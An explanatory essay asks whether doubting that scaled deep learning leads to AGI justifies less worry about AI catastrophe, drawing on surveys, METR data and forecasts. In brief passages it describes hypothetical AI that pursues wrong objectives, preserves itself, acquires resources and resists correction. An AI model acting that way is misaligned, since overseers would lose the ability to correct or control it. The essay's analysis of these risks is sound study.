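# Does Doubt About Deep Learning's Path to General AI Justify Less Concern About AI Danger?

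## The argument from doubt to lower concern, and how to test it

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, trains many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the output fits the data. The best-known deep learning systems are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train an LLM first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. Much of the last decade's progress has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters with the same basic method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, puts the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs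 at about fourfold a year.

Many of the largest AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues define it as median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define it as performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Forecasters call a probability distribution over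 the dates when AGI might arrive a "timeline".

The fear is that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, which might follow soon after AGI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) single out two ways such a catastrophe could happen. Terrorists could use a powerful system to do enormous harm, or developers could lose control of a system because they failed at alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

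### From "scaling will fail" to "worry less"

Many critics of deep learning hold that scaling present methods will not produce AGI. Call this belief route doubt. People who hold it often expect AGI to need a new paradigm, a basic method of building AI that differs from present LLMs as much as they differ from what came before. Some of them go on to conclude that fears of catastrophe are premature. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

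1. Scaling present deep learning methods will not produce AGI.
2. Therefore AGI is far off.
3. Therefore an AI catastrophe is unlikely.
4. Therefore people should be less concerned about one.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) gave a clear version of this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He granted that AGI might kill everyone, but argued that LLMs were not AGI and perhaps not even a step towards it, since they only produced text when a human asked for it. He also listed the ways humanity could die quickly, from nuclear war to engineered pathogens, and found no plausible way for an LLM to cause any of them.

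A similar pattern appears in policy analysis. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into positions and attach a date and a policy to each. They pair the view that present architectures suffice with AGI by the early 2030s and urgent investment in safety. They pair the view that deep learning will hit fundamental limits with AGI in the 2050s or later, and with advice to concentrate on governing narrow AI (systems for limited tasks) and avoid preparing too much. They themselves instead recommend preparing for the whole range of scenarios now, because clarity may come too late to act on.

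Each "therefore" in the list needs a further premise. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if no other method will arrive soon, a premise Scott Alexander challenges in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if AI short of AGI cannot cause a catastrophe, and if either a late catastrophe does not count or the extra years will make AGI safer. Step 4 follows only if concern should depend on probability alone, but it should also depend on the size of the loss and how much acting would help.

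### Three doubts that people run together

Someone who says that AI "won't get there" may mean only that LLMs alone will not suffice. AGI could still come from neural networks of a different design, or from LLMs combined with other components. Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who expect targeted innovations of this sort to produce AGI in the 2030s or 2040s.

A stronger claim is that deep learning of any kind will fall short. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) draws on philosophy, neuroscience and learning theory to argue that neural networks are "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding". One respondent to the expert survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) held that neural techniques, including LLMs, could never produce AGI. Alexander replies that the human brain is a neural network, though he grants that deep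 learning only roughly resembles it. A system might also do the full range of human intellectual work without genuine understanding in the philosophical sense, and the danger depends on what the system can do.

The claim that no method will produce AGI for a very long time is about timing, not how AGI will be built. Its extreme form is what Cappelen and colleagues call "technical plateau", in which researchers never build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity because the science is too hard. One argument for a plateau is that intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities rather than a single quantity that can keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the threat may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons could be dangerous enough.

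Doubt about deep learning entails doubt about LLMs, because LLMs are deep learning systems. But neither doubt entails a long wait for general AI. Someone could also expect a long wait without route doubt, if they thought that scaling would work in principle but that chips, electricity or training data would run short for decades. Step 2 follows directly only from the claim about dates, so evidence that LLMs reason badly, however good, does not establish step 2 by itself.

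One argument would connect the claims. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of route doubt in which present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the method that would. Human researchers would then have to make the breakthrough, at human speed. But if LLMs can speed up AI research without being AGI themselves, the breakthrough would come sooner. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's paradigm can reach AGI. They consider forecasts beyond a change of paradigm nearly uninformative, because nobody knows how much computing power or data the next method will need.

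### A sum for a fixed date

A fixed date makes the argument easier to check. Take 2040. By then either scaled-up deep learning will have produced the first AGI, or another route will have, or nobody will have built one. These cases exclude one another and cover everything, so the probability that AI built by that date causes an existential catastrophe is a weighted sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by deep learning) × risk given that + P(AGI by another route) × risk given that + P(no AGI) × risk given that

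"Deep learning" here means present deep learning methods scaled up. A new paradigm counts as another route even if it still uses neural networks.

Any numbers in the sum are judgements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and no historical record to draw on. The figures below are meant only to show how the parts interact.

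Suppose someone gives AGI by deep learning a probability of 0.6, AGI by another route 0.2 and no AGI 0.2. Suppose also that the risk is 10% if AGI arrives by either route and 1% if it does not. The three outcomes then contribute 6%, 2% and 0.2%, for a total risk of 8.2%. If doubt leads this person to lower the probability of AGI by deep learning to 0.2, they must move the other 0.4 to AGI by another route, to no AGI, or to a mix of the two.

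| Case | AGI by deep learning | AGI by another route | No AGI | Total if the other route carries 10% risk | Total if it carries 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubt | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| Freed 0.4 goes to "no AGI" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Freed 0.4 goes to another route | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 14.2% |

If all the probability taken away from deep learning goes to "no AGI", the total risk falls from 8.2% to 4.6%, so the argument holds in that case. If it all goes to another route with the same risk, the total doesn't change. If the other route is twice as dangerous, the same doubt about deep learning raises the total from 10.2% to 14.2%.

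Most doubters would split the freed probability. Let *s* be the share that goes to another route. The total then changes by

0.4 × [*s* × (risk by another route) + (1 − *s*) × (risk with no AGI) − (risk by deep learning)]

If the risk is 10% with AGI from deep learning, 20% with AGI from another route, and 1% without AGI, doubt about deep learning leaves the total risk unchanged when *s*, the share of the probability taken from deep learning that moves to other routes, is 9/19, or about 47%. A doubter should worry less than before if the share is smaller and more if it is larger. If the risk from other routes is also 10%, any share below 100% lowers the total risk.

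Another route could be more dangerous because takeoff, the passage from AI of modest ability to superintelligence, might be fast. The industry has already built an enormous stock of computing power. If that stock is large enough for developers to scale up a new method as soon as someone finds it, a situation known as a compute overhang, takeoff could leave little time to react. But a new method might also be easier to understand and control than neural networks are. Its risk would then be below 10%, and the doubter's total risk would fall whichever way the probability went.

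The last term of the sum is easy to neglect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a formula without it:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a set period. The other letters stand for the chances that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are misaligned from the start, and that an AI with good goals at first later goes wrong and resists correction. With all four at 0.5, the result is about 19%. Halving p₁ halves the result, so doubt about arrival seems to reduce the risk greatly. This is because the formula sets AI risk to zero when transformative AI does not arrive. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the true total should therefore be higher.

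Smith later saw this gap in his own argument. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years after his first essay, he maintains that he was probably right about the LLMs of early 2023. But he had missed that LLMs can write code, and can do so as agents that carry out long tasks without a human at each step. His greatest fear now is that a terrorist could use such a system to design several lethal viruses and get automated laboratories to make them. He does not know whether this is possible, and it would require several things to go wrong together. But it would not require AGI, so he became more worried without having to change his mind about whether LLMs are general.

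AI could keep changing even without AGI. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has already found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI task will keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems stopped improving. This would make both attack and defence cheaper, so the net effect on danger is unclear. If it raised the risk without AGI from 1% to 5%, the opening total would be 9%, and moving the freed 0.4 of probability to "no AGI" would lower that total only to 7%.

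The definition of "catastrophe" also matters. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of humanity's power to make meaningful choices. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but people keep a good deal of personal freedom. A looser definition that included any event that killed millions would raise every risk in the sum. It would probably raise the risk without AGI by the largest factor, since killing millions is far easier than ending humanity's prospects.

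### "By 2040" and "ever"

The same doubt can have a different effect over a longer period. Suppose the believer in scaling and the doubter both put the probability that AGI never comes at 0.1. The believer puts 0.7 on deep learning and 0.2 on another route, and the doubter reverses these. With the earlier risks of 10% for either route and 1% if AGI never comes, both arrive at a total risk of 9.1%. For the period up to 2040, the doubter's total was 4.6% and the believer's was 8.2%. The long-run totals are equal because the doubter expects AGI later and by a different method, but considers it just as likely to come eventually.

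The example simplifies by holding the risks constant. Decades of extra work might lower the risk from AGI, and decades of exposure to powerful AI short of AGI would raise the risk in the last term. Still, the example shows how people who agree about LLMs can disagree about doom. Cappelen and colleagues consider a horizon of a few thousand years, and they note that doubts about scaling may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. They calculate that even a reader who gave humanity an 80% chance of never facing extremely powerful AI would need to be at least 75% confident that humanity would survive such AI to keep the overall risk under 5%.

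So a claim that general AI is "far off" should include a number of years. Sarma and colleagues associate the more sceptical view of deep learning with general AI arriving in the 2050s, and most people now under forty can expect to live until then.

### Probability, urgency and effort

A doubter whose total has fallen still has to say what should follow from it, because "concern" covers several things. One is the probability a person assigns to a catastrophe by some date, and the sum gives only that.

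Another is urgency, the sense of how soon somebody must act. It depends on when the danger might arrive and how long preparation takes. If a problem needs thirty years of research, a threat thirty years away is urgent today. If it needs only five, people can reasonably wait, provided they notice in time when they have to start. To help with this, Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing triggers in advance, such as when AI systems can finish several-week software projects on their own. A person can also assign the danger a high probability and feel little urgency, or the reverse. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) complained that critics mistook warnings about a long-term risk for claims that it was imminent.

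How much effort is worthwhile, in money, talent or restrictions on developers, depends on the probability and size of the loss, the downsides of acting and the difference that acting would make. Suppose a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk. That is 0.82 percentage points in the opening example, and 0.46 after the most reassuring version of the doubt. Losing nearly half the programme's value is a good reason to spend less if it was barely worth its cost before, but a poor one if it was worth many times its cost. Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of extinction would justify large spending on safety. Cappelen and colleagues agree with the doubters that if a technical plateau really holds, it "requires very little of us" in the way of avoiding doom, and safety work should turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. But few people have grounds to be sure enough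 of a plateau to follow that advice.

Doubt about the route to AGI also affects which kinds of work make sense. Techniques for inspecting or correcting LLMs may be of little use if AGI turns out to work differently. Genewein and colleagues instead recommend research into advanced AI that does not depend on any one paradigm. A doubter who expects a new method by the 2040s has reason to move money from the first kind of work to the second, and could do so without cutting the budget.

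## The AAAI survey of 2025 and how the doubt has fared since

Doubt that deep learning will lead to general AI can lower the estimated risk only as far as the doubt is well founded. People who want evidence for it often turn to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. The AAAI published the results in March 2025, alongside chapters by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

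In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This wording covers every current approach, not just LLMs.

The 76% figure probably reflects the answers of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If half of the 475 answered the question about scaling, random error would be about five percentage points either way. Self-selection could distort the figure more, and AAAI warns of it when discussing the embodied AI answers.

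The 76% is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would produce general AI, but it is also easy to misread as a 76% probability that scaling will fail. Suppose the doubters gave scaling a 15% chance of success on average and everyone else gave it 70%. The average across all respondents would be about 28%, which is low but far from negligible.

### What AAAI did not ask

The question about scaling did not cover dates, other routes to AGI or danger. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 or expected no AGI this century. Field's survey of experts did cover existential risk.

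Other parts of the AAAI report give little support for treating doubt about deep learning as a reason to worry less about AI danger. The chapter on embodied AI says that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance. The chapter on ethics and safety sets out the argument that people could lose control of AI: they find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so very capable systems would probably pursue the wrong ones, and nearly any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The chapter also calls it morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that 77% of survey respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

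Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, holds both views. He has warned for years about the existential risk from AI, and in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* he calls the vast investment in scaling misplaced.

### The panel's reasons and the record since

The panel based its technical case on abilities it thought current systems lacked. One was long-term planning, which means breaking a distant goal into steps and revising them along the way. Another was causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if someone intervened, rather than noticing what tends to occur together. The panel also named memory and continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills after training without losing old ones. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also lists a weak grasp of physical reality as a shortcoming.

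The evidence has changed most on planning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, horizons would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in under ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in just under two years.

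Two reanalyses help show how far to trust these figures. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since one kind of systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but the gains since March 2025 lie above that range.

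A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated how well its agents do on work its own researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

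On those figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the models compared are not all the same. The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on a general benchmark index into METR-style task lengths and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the best models of September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. He argues that benchmark makers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and that real work is messier.

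Naam also responds to objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies whose data he used, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would especially distort the 80% figure, because a handful at every length would keep even an excellent agent below 80%. So 12 minutes probably understates what the agents can do, just as 27 hours overstates what they can do in an office. Both sets of data still show improvement. Success rates at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months, which would not happen if the agents had a fixed inability to plan.

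The panel also described LLM reasoning as merely "plausible", with no guarantee of correctness. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (April 2026), a blog summary of the panel's findings, still described LLMs as good at language that sounds like reasoning. This weakness does less harm in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often reject a wrong answer however convincing it sounds. Developers can also train a model on enormous numbers of attempts graded by computer. This form of reinforcement learning has driven the gains in both fields, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

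Progress is harder to find on tasks that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

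The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

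These results bear on causal reasoning only indirectly. In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel argues that a system that only takes in text or video will typically learn correlations, while one that acts can test and revise causal models. An LLM agent that runs experiments on software also acts, so this distinction no longer separates LLMs from robots as neatly as it did. But the models in Hong's study were weak at interpreting results, which is much of what a scientist needs causal reasoning for.

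Continual learning and memory have the least evidence of progress. The tests by METR, OpenAI and Epoch measure how well a system completes one task after another, not whether it gets better at a job over six months, as a new employee would. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the problem, distinguishes storing information from adapting to it. An agent that writes notes and rereads them stores information, but may make the same kind of mistake next month. The essay cites a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that gave AI a score of zero on long-term memory and continual learning. The essay concludes that nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive, because there is no trend to extend. That undermines confident predictions of a long wait as much as those of a short one.

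### What counts as "current approaches"

It is hard to judge whether the 76% were right, because the methods have changed since the AAAI survey. The main addition is reinforcement learning on reasoning. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker grades each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. Developers also connect models to tools, so that an agent can search, run code, read the result and try again.

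There is a good case for calling all of this scaling. The underlying system is still a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and companies get better results from it by using more computing power. The AAAI panel also knew about this approach. Its chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" and cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained this way, as current research.

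The case for calling reasoning models something new starts with the timing of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up in several measures around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024, though perhaps a smaller one for work that is hard to check. A sudden change of pace would be surprising if progress had come only from making the same kind of model bigger. The panel also presented reasoning models as an attempt to overcome the limits of LLMs, alongside "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

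Many respondents expected such a combination, and 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. An agent that hands part of a problem to a calculator or a formal reasoning program already combines the two, so these respondents could count tool use partly in their favour. But the LLM still decides when to call the tool and what to do with the result, and it is hard to say how much of the reasoning the symbolic part does.

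The verdict on the doubters therefore depends on how one reads the question.

| If AGI comes from | "Current approaches" means larger LLMs trained on more text | "Current approaches" also includes reinforcement learning and tools |
|---|---|---|
| A larger LLM trained only to predict text | Doubters wrong | Doubters wrong |
| An LLM with far more reinforcement learning and better tools | Doubters right | Doubters wrong |
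| An LLM with a new way to keep learning after training | Doubters right | Open to dispute |
| A system that is not an LLM | Doubters right | Doubters right |

On the narrow reading, the doubters are right in three of the four cases. In one of those three, AGI arrives in 2028 from methods that companies already use, so being right in that sense would not be reassuring. The broad reading is more useful for judging danger because it depends on whether AGI still requires a new invention. The doubt has also weakened more on the broad reading since March 2025.

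Reinforcement learning might still turn out to be a one-off gain. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that METR's measure was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's figures for November show a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. Growth has therefore not slowed yet, though it could still do so in 2027, as the post predicted.

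### How forecasts have changed

Many forecasters have moved their dates closer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks.

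The largest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this, even the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

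Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR had published such an estimate a few days earlier, judging that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

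Doubling the pace of research would weaken the argument that the next method must wait for humans working at human speed. The argument still has some force, because LLMs may help most with experiments on existing methods and least with ideas for new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and says the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

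In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Many reactions missed this distinction. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them later even though it has not done so yet. Some improvements might work only in larger systems, and extra researchers, human or artificial, would then have to wait for more chips. He also thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from more research effort.

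Naam rejects the short forecasts. He argues that they extend benchmark trends that performance on real work does not follow, and that the gap between the two is growing. His data are a good reason to doubt that agents will do a year's work unaided in 2027. They are a weaker reason to expect decades of delay, since they cover only a few months and show agents getting better.

### The doubt that remains

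One strong version of route doubt looks hard to defend at the end of 2026. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) listed hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claimed that LLMs had made no progress on any of them. For planning and reliability, that claim is difficult to reconcile with the growth in task lengths and in success rates at OpenAI, though both problems remain unsolved.

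A narrower doubt fits the evidence much better. Present methods produce great skill wherever developers can set a system many problems and mark the answers automatically, but general intelligence also requires abilities that nobody has found a way to train like this, such as learning on the job and judging which questions are worth asking. If so, more computing power will keep raising scores in mathematics and software without closing the gap, and AGI will need at least one further invention. METR's and Epoch's results on judgement support this view, although the improvement in designing evaluations counts somewhat against it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and holds that LLMs will never be enough.

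Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, holds a milder version of this doubt. He lists continual learning, world models (internal models of how an environment behaves) and planning among the abilities still needed for AGI. Yet *The Free Press Journal* (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that he expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A commenter in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* could not see what would justify such confidence and suggested that people forecast each missing ability separately, guessing that most would then arrive at later dates.

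That exercise would expose some wishful thinking, but it could also produce a probability that is too low. If five abilities each have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and the chances are independent, the probability of having all five is only about 8%. If one discovery would deliver all five, the probability is 60%. Reinforcement learning improved AI's mathematics and programming at the same time, so independence is a poor assumption, but nobody knows whether the remaining problems are linked in the same way. Bouchard and Hassabis both name continual learning and planning as unsolved, and they disagree mostly about how long the solutions will take.

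## Etzioni's 2016 survey and whether a distant date means no threat

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI was no threat for now because the abilities it lacked would take decades to find. "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" challenged the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people outside the field that such AI could end in catastrophe. Etzioni's main evidence was a survey.

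### One question to 193 fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI sent Etzioni's anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. The survey's single question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

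| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the answers of 92.5% of the fellows supported his view. Some fellows added comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one who expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never".

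The answers contain less information about dates than the 92.5% suggests. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, and a fellow who chose it could also have thought an earlier arrival quite possible. Suppose the six fellows who chose 10–25 years gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving by 2041, the 54 who chose more than 25 years gave it 20%, and the 20 who chose never gave it none. The average would be 19%, well above the 7.5% in the table.

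Etzioni also cited the survey in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview from the same autumn, when asked why human-level AI was at least 25 years away. But the fellows had answered a question about superintelligence, which is AI far above human level. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 could still expect human-level AI in 2035.

Etzioni's own reasons for expecting a long wait concerned the limits of deep learning. He told Scientific American that it was "unbeatable" at finding patterns when developers had plenty of computing power and labelled data. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had learned from 30 million positions. A student preparing for an exam has far fewer examples to study, and learns instead from books, advice and conversation. Etzioni's institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams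 tried, and none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

Asked why respected scientists warn about AI, Etzioni said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom the human race within a thousand years or more, but he did not want that discussion to distract people from jobs and weapons. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that he thought it reasonable to consider malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. His position was therefore milder than the title of his article. By 2019 the article had a new title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.

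### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about dates and then drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's interpretation implied that Russell saw no threat, when he clearly did. It would also have misclassified Bostrom, who thought expert surveys gave too little probability to late dates and had written that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be close. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since only 25% said "never".

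They also noted that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about danger. In his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is weaker evidence of existential danger than it sounds, because an outcome can be bad on balance without coming close to extinction.

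In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), Luke Muehlhauser gave the averages for what appears to be the same survey. He then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. On average, the researchers gave "on balance good" the highest probability, 40%, and existential catastrophe 8%. Few of them can have thought disaster the most likely outcome. But 8% is a high probability for an existential catastrophe, and it does not fit Etzioni's claim that experts saw no threat. Neither survey is strong evidence about the whole field, since most of the people invited to each did not reply.

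The two surveys agreed on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought human-level AI would take over 25 years to become even 50% likely. So the dispute was about what a late date implies, and more polling on dates could not have settled it.

Etzioni published a short response on 2 November 2016, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he and his critics agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had offered "unique data". He also said they agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details, but "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his data concerned only dates.

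### Climate change, Mars and when to start

Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, many of which are more than 25 years away. The comparison shows that distance alone is no reason to dismiss a danger, but not that AI deserved as much attention as climate change in 2016. Scientists could already measure the warming and knew which emissions caused it, while nobody knew what kind of system AGI would be.

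In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it today. Ng based this on doubt about the methods of the time. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", because translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports the shorter version that spread, in which Ng told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

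The longer version is a better argument because it addresses whether early work can achieve anything. If AGI will use methods that nobody has invented yet, much of today's safety research might not apply to it. But in using the Mars example, Ng assumed that early work is pointless, which is what he needed to show. A participant in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) objected that Ng had picked a problem on which early work is obviously pointless.

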